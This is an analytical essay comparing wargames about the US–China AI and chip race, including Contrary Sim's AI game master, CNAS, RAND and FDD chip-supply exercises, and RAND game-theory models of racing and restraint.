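The game has six rounds. According to the rules, each covers about six months and the whole game runs from mid-2026 to mid-2028, although six rounds fit into two years only if each covers four months. In every round, the teams get 30 seconds to read the news and two minutes each for open debate, private talks and writing their orders, so a whole game has 39 minutes of timed play.

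Each team secretly submits one to three free-form actions per round. The AI game master then describes the combined outcome and updates each team's four scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are hidden from the other teams until the end. The highest composite score wins. Players also have secret objectives, which count separately.

Contrary Research has put the rules and team briefings online but does not appear to have published any results of play. Without final scores or examples of the AI system's rulings, readers can learn from the game how its designers see the race, but not how players behave in it.

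In Contrary Sim, China begins well behind the United States. The China team's briefing, *People's Republic of China*, starts China with 35 points for Compute Parity, and a score of 70 means it has "effectively closed the gap." Its best chips are two generations behind TSMC's, it depends on imports, and its stockpile will run out in about two years. More than 70% of its compute is in one place, the nuclear-powered Tianwan zone. By contrast, OpenBrain spends $40 billion a year on compute and starts with a Capability Lead score of 80, according to Contrary Sim's *OpenBrain*.

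China's other scores are higher: 55 for Strategic Autonomy (independence from Western technology), 60 for Economic Growth and 50 for Global Influence. It also has agents inside American laboratories and partners in more than 140 countries through the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme.

### A chip ban in Contrary Sim

One sample action in the rules is an emergency ban on exporting "all chips above 50 TFLOPS to China and allied nations". A TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second. Nvidia's H200 reaches roughly 1,000 TFLOPS at the precision commonly used for AI, so the ban would cover every advanced AI chip. The AI game master would have to decide whether "allied nations" means China's partners or America's own allies.

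Because actions are secret and simultaneous, China cannot respond to a surprise ban until the next round. If the American team threatens the ban in open debate first, China can offer a deal or order extra chips in the same round.

The stockpile should also delay the damage. If Washington imposes the ban in the first round, a two-year reserve lasts until mid-2028, when the game is due to end. An AI game master that tracked the reserve would therefore barely lower China's score. Deducting ten points at once would treat compute as a flow, as if China had no reserve to draw on.

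An attack on Tianwan would be much worse for China than the ban. In the earlier invented example, China has 1 million chips. If 70% of them were in Tianwan, a successful strike would leave 300,000, and the ban would then prevent China from replacing the lost chips with imports. A cautious Chinese team might respond to a ban by moving its chips to several sites before trying to obtain more.

Players can write any reply they like. The table sets out some likely ones, with the scores that the briefing connects to them.

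| China's reply to the ban | Score it could raise | What the AI game master has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Steal OpenBrain's models | Compute Parity | Whether the agents escape detection, and how useful a model is to a team short of chips |
| Build chip factories | Compute Parity and Strategic Autonomy | When the factories start producing |
| Develop more efficient algorithms | Compute Parity | How many missing chips the improvement makes up for |
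| Offer the EU market access and accept its AI rules | Global Influence, perhaps Economic Growth | How much the deal is worth if the EU team agrees |
| Smuggle chips or rent them abroad | Unclear, because the briefing mentions only domestic production | How many chips China gets and whether they count |

Of these, only the EU deal depends on another team's consent. Contrary Sim describes the EU as a potential partner that doesn't want American dominance either, but warns China's players that trust is low.

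The briefing does not mention smuggling, mineral exports or a move against Taiwan, and players with only two minutes to write their orders may not think of them. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a different role-play, with a human moderator. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had increased the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The AI game master in Contrary Sim can introduce crises, so it could make the same connection, but no published rule requires it to.

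### When compute parity is the goal

In the 2021 game of Intelligence Rising, China's player could ignore chips because he had a way to win through cyber power. The Chinese team in Contrary Sim, by contrast, has instructions to achieve compute parity or "find asymmetric alternatives". If it spends the whole game on chip factories and model theft, it may only be following its briefing, so that would be weak evidence of whether a real Chinese government would put chips first.

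The EU team has even less AI capability than China, with no leading laboratories and limited compute. Contrary Sim's *EU & Global Coalition* gives it the task of establishing enforceable international rules and preventing an arms race, so its players have no reason to spend their actions on catching up. Prometheus must keep pace with OpenBrain, according to Contrary Sim's *Prometheus AI*, because a company that falls too far behind cannot influence the race. By assigning these tasks, the designers have decided in advance which lagging teams will try to catch up.

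A parity goal also makes some agreements less attractive. Compute Parity measures how close China is to matching American AI capability, so a treaty that froze both countries' progress would leave China's score at 35. A deal would raise the score only if it gave China chips or technology, or slowed the United States more than China. The worried Chinese government in the AI Futures session had a reason to want a pause for its own sake, but a Chinese team in Contrary Sim would probably ask for something in return for one.

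China can also get closer to parity by holding the United States back. Damage to OpenBrain's data centres would narrow the gap even if China gained no chips. The briefing also suggests that Prometheus's safety concerns could slow the American programme, which would benefit China without any action on its part.

Despite its name, Compute Parity rises with stolen models and better algorithms as well as with chip production, which makes it similar to the research capacity score in Intelligence Rising. China could reach 70 through theft without any change to its data centres. Counting its chips separately would show whether it had overcome the ban or just found a substitute for chips.

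Players who study the scoring might decide that chips matter less than the briefing implies. The rules don't specify how the game combines the four scores. If it takes a simple average, China starts at 50, and a 12-point gain in Global Influence counts as much as a 12-point gain in Compute Parity. A team facing a chip ban could concentrate on trade and foreign partnerships, and might win while remaining far behind in AI.

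Organisers of Contrary Sim could find out how much China's parity goal matters by removing it from the briefing in some sessions, letting the players choose their own aims, and leaving everything else the same. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) took a similar approach to a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, with AI systems as the players. The players avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. A third test gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

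### An AI system as referee

In Free Kriegsspiel, a 19th-century form of wargame, an experienced umpire decided the results rather than looking them up in tables. Free Kriegsspiel inspired the U.S. Army War College (2026) to use language models to create wargame scenarios. Contrary Sim gives the umpire's job to an AI system.

The AI game master can respond to up to 15 actions at once, which would be hard for a person in a game with two-minute phases. But it has to make the same judgements about chips as a human facilitator. In another of the sample actions, China puts $15 billion into chip factories. At TSMC's pace of more than five years for a new chip technology, a Chinese programme to catch up with the best chips would produce none of them before the game ended, so a strict referee would leave Compute Parity unchanged.

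A generous referee might reward the plan immediately. The rules give +12 as an example of a one-round change in a score. Three increases of that size would take China from 35 to 71, closing the gap before the new factories had made a chip. The published rules don't prevent this because they include no construction times or count of chips.

Smuggling leaves even more room for judgement. Contrary Research promises "no dice" and "no luck", and tells players to be specific. A team that names a shell company in Malaysia and describes a shipping route may therefore get more chips than one that just orders its spies to smuggle some, so the outcome could depend on how well players write.

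Luck may still affect the outcome, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same smuggling plan could work in one session and fail in another. The rules don't include the model's name or instructions, so players can't estimate their chances as they can with dice.

The story that comes with the game may also influence the rulings. In its timeline, China steals an American AI model in a two-hour cyberattack in early 2027. According to the briefing, China's agents have "proven operational capability". An AI game master given both texts would have good reason to let a theft succeed, and the players have good reason to attempt one. If Chinese teams steal models in most sessions, the designers' story would explain this at least as well as the chip ban.

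Organisers can test an AI referee by giving it the same position and the same smuggling plan 100 times and counting how often the plan works. This would be impractical with a human facilitator, who would remember the earlier rulings. Organisers can then change one detail, such as the number of chips or the length of the description, and repeat the test. If a detailed plan succeeds 80 times and a one-line version of it only 40 times, the referee is rewarding how the plan is written.

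## Wargames about the semiconductor supply itself

Contrary Sim has no rules for making chips, but other exercises are about the chip industry itself. Their teams compete over factories, engineers, materials and fuel, and AI is one of many uses for the chips.

### Competing for Taiwan's plants without a war

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran one of the most detailed of these games online in April 2021. CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes how 30 senior people from government, industry and civil society played on American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams. The scenario began in January 2025 and ran for four turns of a year each. After a political crisis over American support for Taiwan, TSMC found corrupted code in the production systems of three plants, which stopped work for two months. This left the world short of the most advanced chips,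 and nobody knew whether the cause was a software fault or a cyberattack.

Teams could take diplomatic, informational, military, economic or civil action, but had to specify a target and an intended effect. In CNAS's example, China launches a cyberattack on the air filters at a TSMC site in Hsinchu to stop it from making 2-nanometre chips, one of the newest generations. CNAS staff decided whether each action worked, using rules based on a simplified model of the industry. The model covered chip design, memory, factories, customers, equipment makers (above all ASML) and materials (particularly the light-sensitive chemicals from Japan that chipmakers use to print circuits).

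The game recorded results using five measures: public sentiment, how much technology a country used, the financial health of its companies, chip production and chip demand. A subsidy could therefore keep a company solvent without increasing chip production, and sabotage could cut production while demand stayed the same. In Intelligence Rising, most of these effects would appear as a change in research capacity or budget.

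Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* quotes CNAS's account of the Chinese team's strategy, which relied heavily on economic tools. The team offered conditional access to Chinese markets and finance, paid to attract foreign talent and subsidised joint research. It kept up restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports and tourism, and bought stakes in TSMC and foreign companies such as ASML to get preferential access to chips. It used military force only to support these measures or to distract attention from its long-term strategy. In reality, the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could try to block such share purchases.

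The absence of an invasion is weak evidence of Chinese restraint, because CNAS designed the game to explore how China could gain influence over Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war. China had reason to put a lot of effort into this, since CNAS (2022) estimates that control of Taiwan's plants and skilled workers would give China about half of the world's chip-making capacity and almost all of the most advanced capacity.

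The Taiwanese team wanted to keep advanced production at home. It tried to make the United States more dependent on TSMC, much as Gulf states had exchanged oil for American protection. It also tried to make China more dependent, which would hold back Chinese competitors and give Taiwan some leverage over Beijing. People often call this idea the "silicon shield" because other countries' dependence on Taiwan's chips is supposed to deter a war over the island.

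This policy conflicted with American plans. The US team tried to negotiate technology sharing and the construction of advanced plants outside Taiwan, but the talks failed and damaged relations. According to *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (Barnes, 2022), the Americans also wanted to bring chip engineers to safety in the United States, but Taiwan resisted because it feared a brain drain. Becca Wasser, who helped design the game, said that whatever the US team tried alone "really fell flat". The rules contributed to this by giving joint actions a better chance of success.

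CNAS ran the game only once and concluded that Taiwan was unlikely to support moving much advanced production abroad. Later events have partly contradicted this. Although the American team failed in the game, TSMC has since started advanced production in Arizona. It still introduces each new generation in Taiwan, which is consistent with Taiwan's wish in the game to keep the newest technology.

Bonny Lin, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told Barnes that China would consider the political and military costs of invading Taiwan, and that chips would probably not be among its top three reasons for using force. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, however, named compute as the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan in around a third of their most recent games. Lin was speaking before the US controls on AI chips, about a Chinese government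 that had no reason to think the next few years would decide who controlled the most advanced AI, whereas players in an AI race game have been told that those years might.

### If Taiwan's chips stop

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a RAND exercise that examined a more severe disruption. Players from the US executive branch, Congress and industries that use chips formed three teams, one for each group. The organisers scripted the actions of China, Taiwan and the rest of the world. They gave each team suggested responses and judged whether any others the players proposed would work.

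The scenario began in 2025. China demanded that Taiwan accept unification, started inspecting all ships and aircraft going to or from the island, and banned Taiwan from selling high-end chips to the United States. RAND ran two versions of what happened next.

In one version, Taiwan agreed to unify after a year of debate. China took over TSMC's plants without interrupting production, and its share of the world's high-end logic chips (the ones that do calculations) rose from 2% to 43%. Skilled workers then began to leave Taiwan, and the American teams had to decide how to respond.

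The government players wanted to act quickly to protect American technology. The industry players wanted to continue business as usual, and thought that restrictions from Washington would hurt them more than Chinese ownership of the plants. They also opposed encouraging Taiwanese engineers to emigrate. A game in which the US government and American companies form one team would leave out this disagreement, which China could exploit by continuing to supply chips to companies that lobbied against sanctions.

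China would still have needed foreign help, because the United States and Europe owned 94% of the intellectual property used in high-end chips. Martin and colleagues warn that if China had the factories and the West kept its designs, nobody might be able to get new and advanced chips. A single research score cannot represent a deadlock in which each side controls something the other needs.

In the other version, Taiwan refused to unify and tried to reduce tension by halting its high-end chip exports to every country. China responded by cutting the island's fuel imports to the minimum needed for basic services. All chip production there stopped, which removed 41% of the world's capacity for high-end logic chips and 35% for low-end ones. Taiwan threatened to destroy its plants if China invaded.

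Many players were surprised by how much the United States depended on Taiwan, and first asked for more analysis. Some suggested stockpiling chips or recycling old ones. Martin and colleagues reject stockpiling because companies design advanced chips for particular products, and recycling because it still requires factories. The objection to stockpiling applies more to smartwatch processors than to AI chips, since many companies can use the same Nvidia chip in their data centres. A Chinese or American team in an AI game could sensibly stockpile chips before a crisis.

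Industry's attitude changed once chip deliveries stopped. All three groups leaned towards having the government ration the remaining chips, though Martin and colleagues write that none of the players thought central planning was a good solution. Building replacement factories would take the US and its allies two to five years. The players faced a choice between giving in to China and supporting Taiwan through a possible global depression, partly because the organisers had excluded war.

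RAND counts all chips below 22 nanometres as high-end, a category that includes many products besides AI chips. The United States and Europe made 44% of these chips and Taiwan made 41%, so after the shutdown the United States and Europe would have about three quarters of the remaining supply, and China about 3%. But Taiwan made more than 90% of chips below 10 nanometres, the group that includes AI chips. A designer who used the wider category would conclude that the shutdown strengthened America's position in AI, even if American laboratories could buy hardly any new chips.

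Martin and colleagues worry that China might be able to endure a shutdown for longer, partly because its government could direct the whole economy towards new factories, but they did not analyse how quickly it could replace Western equipment. In another exercise, the MIT Security Studies Program's *2023 US-China Economic Conflict Simulation*, thirty experts played nearly a dozen countries over two days, with the United States using economic tools in a crisis over Taiwan. Gilboy and Heginbotham's *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* concludes from this simulation that China would suffer more than America and its allies if economic conflict escalated. Both views could be right, since China might cope better without Taiwan's chips but worse without its foreign customers.

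### Cutting off power instead of chips

China can stop Taiwan's chip plants by disrupting the island's energy imports, without attacking the plants or banning their exports. In summer 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, and a research centre in Taipei simulated Chinese pressure on those imports. According to FDD (2025), China is likely to begin with disinformation and cyberattacks and may then delay or divert fuel ships, without invading.

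FDD expects that a successful squeeze on liquefied natural gas would halve the capacity of Taiwan's electricity grid. The government would eventually have to choose whether to supply power to hospitals, schools and homes or to chipmakers such as TSMC. If it protected the public, the rest of the world would lose most of its advanced chips.

This gives Taiwan a decision that most AI games leave to the facilitator. If Taiwan had its own team, American players could offer it fuel or money to keep the plants running, and Chinese players could offer to let the gas through in return for chips. FDD also argues that China's advantage would fade if Taiwan withstood the initial pressure. Short games may therefore make this tactic look more effective than it is.

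### Older chips and minerals

In April 2023, CNAS ran an exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, set in 2027, for the House select committee on competition with China. CNAS's *Bad Blood* (2023) reports that the members of Congress played the president's advisers, while two CNAS experts played China. The American team could choose from three economic strategies, and decided to sanction several Chinese state-owned banks and threaten further measures.

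China sold its US government bonds and banned exports of consumer electronics to the United States. When the Americans increased the financial pressure, it also banned exports of legacy chips and of energetics, the explosive and propellant materials used in weapons. Legacy chips are older, simpler chips used in products such as cars and household appliances. A country far behind in AI chips can still make enough legacy chips for a ban to seriously disrupt other countries. Martin and colleagues, for example, blame a fire at one Japanese factory for the worldwide shortage of car chips in 2021.

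The exercise covered only six days of war, in two three-day moves. If a carmaker had a 30-day supply of legacy chips, the Chinese ban would not have stopped any of its production lines by the end of the game, and would have been useful mainly as a threat. CNAS used a simple model with an element of chance to estimate the effect of economic pressure, and more elaborate models for combat. It listed the role of economic warfare among the lessons that needed more research before Congress could act on them.

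China can also withhold minerals. *Critical minerals in crisis* (Blakemore, Harmon and Engelke, 2025) describes a workshop that the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, held in July 2025 for experts from government, industry and academia. The organisers scripted China's moves in advance. In their scenario, China stopped licensing exports of three materials to American companies: neodymium and dysprosium, two rare earths used in magnets, and refined manganese, which battery makers need. The ban took full effect after a month, so the Americans had a little time to build up stocks.

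The participants discussed giving defence companies priority, paying for new mines and refineries, and buying from allies with larger stockpiles, such as Japan and South Korea. The US could also threaten to restrict its own exports, including semiconductors. Blakemore and colleagues estimate that other sources might replace only about 10% of the lost Chinese supply in the first year, and less for dysprosium. They also expect traders to send minerals through third countries, which would push up prices. In a second stage, drought and heat reduced production in countries such as Australia and South Africa, leaving the US with fewer alternative suppliers.

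The United States was the dependent side here, and many of its options resemble China's under a chip ban. Either country might hoard supplies before a deadline, subsidise domestic production, buy through other countries or threaten to withhold something in return. A game that lets only the United States restrict exports would make these tactics look unique to China.

The scenario may exaggerate how much pressure the ban would put on Washington. Blakemore and colleagues estimate the American economy's losses after a year at $1.6 billion for dysprosium, $154 million for neodymium and $96 million for manganese. The total is less than $2 billion, in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. China's leverage would come from shortages in weapons and a few other industries, not from the overall economic cost.

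This kind of retaliation is realistic. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States a day after Washington announced new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China stopped rare earth exports entirely in May 2025, after the US clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chip. China had already restricted some of these exports in response to American tariffs, so the chip rules were probably not the only reason for the halt.

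Beijing can also target the companies meant to replace its supplies. In June 2026, it put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export-control blacklist. FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026) identifies them as the largest recipients of federal investment in American rare earth production, with $550 million for MP Materials and $1.6 billion for USA Rare Earth. A wargame could represent this as an attack on the other side's future supply, much like an American ban on selling chipmaking machines to China.

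China can refuse chips that Washington is willing to sell. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes Beijing blocking purchases of American chips as Huawei's replacements entered mass production. This gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers but leaves Chinese AI companies with fewer or worse chips in the short term. A player would consider it only if the game lasted long enough for the domestic industry to benefit and tracked chipmakers separately from AI companies.

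### Pressure on other countries

An American chip embargo needs foreign help, particularly from the Netherlands, where ASML is based. *No Winners in This Game* (CNAS, 2023), a study that included a game set before a possible war over Taiwan, found that sanctions imposed by the US alone would be severely limited in what they could achieve. China could therefore respond to an embargo by trying to divide the countries enforcing it.

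*Europe's Taiwan Dilemma* (Szatkowski, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that tested Europe's reaction to a crisis over Taiwan. Experts represented ten European countries, including the Netherlands, along with the EU, NATO, the United States, Taiwan and other partners. The crisis began in October 2028 with a Chinese quarantine presented as a tax inspection, and led to a blockade and then open war by March 2029. At first, dependence on Chinese supplies made the EU reluctant to impose economic costs on China. By the last phase, European countries were applying sanctions and supplying the American war effort.

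If Europe behaved the same way over a chip embargo, China would have its best chance of weakening the embargo at the start. It could promise minerals to countries that kept selling it chipmaking equipment and withhold them from the rest. Real Chinese controls have already affected countries differently. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that European imports have rebounded, while American imports have not returned to their 2024 level.

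Europe might also side with Washington. In a CNAS trade wargame in March 2025, the American team made deals with teams for Europe and North America and agreed with them on common policies to reduce dependence on China (CNAS, 2025). Trade negotiators in that game were trying to avoid tariffs, whereas the Europeans in the Taiwan exercise faced a possible war and Russian pressure at home. A facilitator who speaks for all of Europe in an AI game has to choose one of these reactions, and the choice could determine whether China gets the machines it needs.

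Conducttr's *Try a Demo* describes a game in which 40 players from four industries, including semiconductors, had to find new suppliers of rare earths or switch to technologies that didn't need them. Few AI wargames let a chipmaker redesign its products to get around a shortage, although this could weaken an export ban more than diplomacy would.

### What a single research score leaves out

In Intelligence Rising, a mineral ban, a gas blockade and the poaching of five engineers might each reduce Alphabet's research capacity by one point, and Alphabet could recover that point in the same way each time. The table lists what a game would need to track for each Chinese response to have its own effect.

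| China's reply to a chip embargo | What the game needs to track | Likely result with a single research score |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold minerals | Which factories use them, existing stocks and other suppliers | The American score falls at once or not at all |
| Stop selling older chips | Industries that use them, separately from AI | No effect, because AI research doesn't use them |
| Buy or rent AI chips through third countries | Sellers, routes, rented data centres and enforcement | China's score rises by whatever the facilitator thinks plausible |
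| Squeeze Taiwan's energy supply | Fuel stocks and how Taiwan shares out electricity | The same effect as a blockade |
| Buy into TSMC or ASML | Ownership and who receives the company's products | The same effect as any other investment |

None of the chip exercises tracked everything in the table. The CNAS game came closest, but its staff still had to decide how likely each action was to succeed. Organisers have to guess more numbers in a more detailed game, but players can see which assumption they disagree with. An expert who thinks a stockpile would last a year can challenge a figure of six months, but would struggle to say why a mineral ban should reduce research capacity by one point instead of two.

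The separate steps matter when goods pass through third countries. If American companies can buy Chinese minerals from a trader in another country, China has to police that country's exports, just as Washington does with chips sold through Malaysia. Each side then needs help from governments that profit from the trade. In a game with one score, the American team has no reason to ask whether a concession on minerals would persuade such a government to stop chip smuggling.

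The earlier hypothetical example of chip supplies shows how the details can reverse the effect of a mineral ban. In that example, Taiwan supplies 2 million new AI chips a year to the United States and, without an embargo, 300,000 to China. Suppose TSMC gets 60% of an essential material from China, has six months' supply of it and can replace a tenth of what it loses.

If China bans sales of the material only to the United States, American chip deliveries stay the same, because TSMC uses the material in Taiwan. If China also bans sales to Taiwan, deliveries don't change for six months. TSMC then has 46% of the material it needs, made up of the 40% from other countries and a tenth of the missing 60%. If it cuts all production equally, American deliveries fall to 1.46 million in the first year and 920,000 in the second.

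TSMC would probably not cut all production equally. AI chips are among its most profitable products, so it could give them priority and make fewer phone chips. The ban might then badly damage the phone industry but barely affect American AI. A Chinese team that wanted to slow OpenBrain would have to find a material with few other uses, or another way to pressure Washington.

How much the ban would harm China depends on whether the American embargo is already in force. Without an embargo, China's imports of AI chips from Taiwan would fall from 300,000 a year to 138,000 once TSMC's stocks ran out. Under an embargo, China would lose no AI chips from Taiwan because it would already be receiving none. It would still suffer from a shortage of other chips and from a global recession, but it would have one less reason to leave TSMC alone. The Taiwanese team in the CNAS game tried to make China more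 dependent on TSMC, and an American chip embargo works against that strategy.

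## How far rules, starting positions and players decided the outcome

Teams that were behind stole AI models, attacked the leader, bargained or achieved very little, depending on the exercise. The table shows what they did alongside the conditions they played under. "Free-form" means players could invent their own moves involving chips.

| Exercise | How it represents compute | Behind at the start | China's side | Chip moves on offer | Goal | What the lagging side did |
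|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 2021 game | Part of a general research score | China | Played | Free-form | The most advanced AI, developed safely, or a three-point lead in another score | Built up cyber power, appealed for cooperation, attacked Alphabet |
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | The same, perhaps with a separate compute rule in a few games | Usually China | Played | Free-form | The same | Stole AI secrets, sometimes attacked the leader or seized TSMC |
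| AI Futures, cautious US | Sets how many AIs each side can run | China | Played | Apparently free-form | No scoring published | Accepted a pause |
| AI Futures, cautious China | The same | China | Played | Apparently free-form | No scoring published | Found no deal the US would accept |
| Animal welfare version of the AI Futures game | Not published | China | Played | Apparently free-form | No scoring published | Made more chips, bought components from the EU, stockpiled food |
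| RAND, Two Moonshots | Real-world levels | Neither side clearly | Scripted | None in the published summary | Advise the president | China spent $200 billion, as the script required |
| RAND, Cyber Surprise | Real-world levels | United States, in AI for cyber operations | Scripted rival | Unclear | Advise the president | Favoured acquiring or disrupting the rival's model and building its own |
| RAND, Breakwater | Not published | Not published | One player leads each power | Investment, secrecy or attack, but no chip ban | Not published | Not published |
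| Contrary Sim | Compute Parity score from 0 to 100 | China and the EU | Played | Free-form, with a chip ban among the samples | Highest combined score | No results published |
| CNAS chip game, 2021 | Chip production and demand | China, in advanced chips | Played | Free-form, with a stated target and effect | Five measures, no overall winner reported | Used trade, investment and recruitment to gain influence over Taiwan's chips |
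| RAND supply chain exercise | Shares of world chip capacity | United States, once it loses Taiwan's chips | Scripted | Suggested or free-form | None reported | Asked for more analysis, leaned towards rationing |

The eleven rows are less independent than they seem, because the same small group designed and ran all the Intelligence Rising games, RAND built four of the exercises, and another four draw on the *AI 2027* scenario. One designer's early assumption could have spread to several games.

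### Which behaviours recur

Lagging teams in Intelligence Rising, which has dice, scores and a winner, tried both to obtain the leader's AI and to damage it. American participants in Cyber Surprise, who were also behind, recommended the same two actions, although that game has no dice, scores or winner. The scoring in Intelligence Rising therefore can't fully explain why lagging sides chose these actions.

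In Intelligence Rising and the animal welfare version of the AI Futures game, lagging Chinese teams also invested in manufacturing the chips they lacked. Chinese teams often sought an agreement too, but whether they got one depended mostly on the Americans.

Other behaviours appeared only where the rules or starting conditions allowed them. China could win the 2021 game of Intelligence Rising without catching up in AI because the rules reward a large enough lead in cyber power. It bought stakes in TSMC and ASML in the CNAS game, whose rules covered economic moves and chip companies' finances. Chinese teams in Intelligence Rising nationalised companies more easily than American teams did, partly because the facilitators set them an easier test. A pause in AI development held in the AI Futures session where the American government wanted one from the start.

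### What second place is worth

The clearest influence of the rules is on attacks. Suppose a country gets 100 points for being first to develop the most advanced AI, and the lagging side has a 10% chance of doing so. An attack on the leader would raise this chance to 30%. The war costs the attacker some points whether or not it works, and an attacker that still loses the race gets whatever second place is worth. An attack then pays if

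(increase in the chance of coming first) × (value of first place − value of second place) > cost of the war.

| Value of second place | Highest war cost at which this attack pays | Increase in the chance of winning needed if war costs 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| −100, because the loser fears for its survival | 40 | 10 percentage points |
| 0 | 20 | 20 percentage points |
| 60 | 8 | 50 percentage points |
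| 90 | 2 | No increase is large enough |

In Intelligence Rising, one team wins and the others get nothing, so its players are in the second row. They also lose little by going to war near the end, because an attack uses up hard power and cyber power, and these scores are worthless once the game is over.

Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, but this rule hardly deters a team that already expects to lose. Suppose victory is worth 100 points and everyone losing is worth none. Waiting gives the team a 10% chance of victory, while attacking gives it a 30% chance of victory and a 30% chance of making everyone lose. Otherwise the rival wins. A player who gives no value to a rival's victory expects 10 points from waiting and 30 from attacking. A player who values it at 60 points expects 64 from waiting and 54 from attacking. The American player in 2021 who came to prefer a rival's victory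 to everyone losing would have scored no points if the rival had won.

Real governments could be in any row of the table. A country that comes second may still be able to buy or copy the new technology, which would make second place valuable. If its leaders expect the winner to use AI to destroy their state, second place is worth less than nothing to them. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out variables for judging whether the development of AGI could push states into preventive war. When a game gives nothing for second place, its designers have already decided one of the most important of these variables, which is how much a state loses by coming second.

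Two other exercises suggest that goals affect behaviour even when players earn no points. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found a link between belief in a first-mover advantage and aggressive advice. In League and Dawson's border crisis, the AI players went to nuclear war only after one side received explicit orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't yet tell what causes escalation in such games.

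### RAND's models of the race

A similar inequality explains why countries might race at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI or a war between great powers.

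A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) points and loses c points. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the gain is 16 points. With those values and a c of 10, each country can expect the following points.

| Its own choice | Rival chooses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerated | 66 | 50 |

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. They end up with 50 points each, although both would have had 60 if they had held back.

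If c rises to 25, a country that accelerates alone gets 51 points instead of 60, so neither country has a reason to abandon joint restraint. But joint acceleration is also stable, because a country that slowed down alone would get 19 points instead of 35. This is a coordination game, in which each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will. That is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, disputes that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma.

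Raising the payoff for second place can have the same effect as raising the danger. If the danger (c) stays at 10 but the second-place payoff (B) rises from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating falls to 8 points and joint restraint becomes stable. Wargame designers could therefore make cooperation easier by rewarding the runner-up, without changing anything about AI or chips.

The model has no lagging side. Its two countries have the same prospects and information, and neither can attack the other or cut off its chips. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later work could study unequal payoffs and the possibility that a country might gain by letting its rival go first.

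The model in Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, allows sabotage. In its simplest version, cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that result from AI breakthroughs. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing dangers to both countries.

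Repeated rounds can support cooperation in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, but they add to the instability in Root's, the other RAND model. One likely reason is that a country in the first model can punish its rival only by speeding up, while in Root's it can damage the rival directly.

Standard investment theory advises delay when a project's results are very uncertain, but the United States and China are speeding up AI development even though they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains this as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, so a country that waits and comes second gets almost nothing. Intelligence Rising has a similar payoff, which gives both leading and lagging players a reason to hurry.

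These models show that neither the theft nor the attacks in the games require a reckless Chinese leader, because a cautious player with the same payoffs would often make the same choice. None of the models shows that real governments will behave this way.

### The starting gap and the time left

A lagging side also has to choose between catching up and holding the leader back. Suppose putting everything into chips and research would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 15%, while an attack would raise it to 30%. If first place earns 100 points and second earns none, the investment is worth 5 points on average and the attack is worth 20, before subtracting any losses from the war. In a close race, the same investment might raise a team's chance from 50% to 70%, making an attack much less attractive. A designer who starts China far behind therefore makes attacks more likely.

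China was behind in both AI Futures sessions, but a pause held only when the American government was the cautious one, so the gap alone didn't decide the outcome.

A losing team does not always escalate either. A report on Taiwan wargames republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes 12 games in which a Chinese invasion force faced defeat. Chinese teams recommended using nuclear weapons in seven of them, and the results of those seven varied widely. In two, the Americans withdrew and accepted a Chinese enclave on Taiwan. In three, they retaliated against China's society rather than its forces, which led to a global catastrophe.

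The time left affects both cooperation and attacks. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the race continue for an unknown number of rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and both countries then receive smaller returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country must stick to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

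((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the part in square brackets is 16 − 10, or 6. Suppose restraint earns a country one point more per round than accelerating alone, perhaps because customers prefer safer products. With a 50% chance of AGI in each round, the left side is 6, so restraint breaks down. With a 10% chance, it falls to 0.67 and restraint holds. The countries have more to gain from good relations when they expect to keep dealing with each other.

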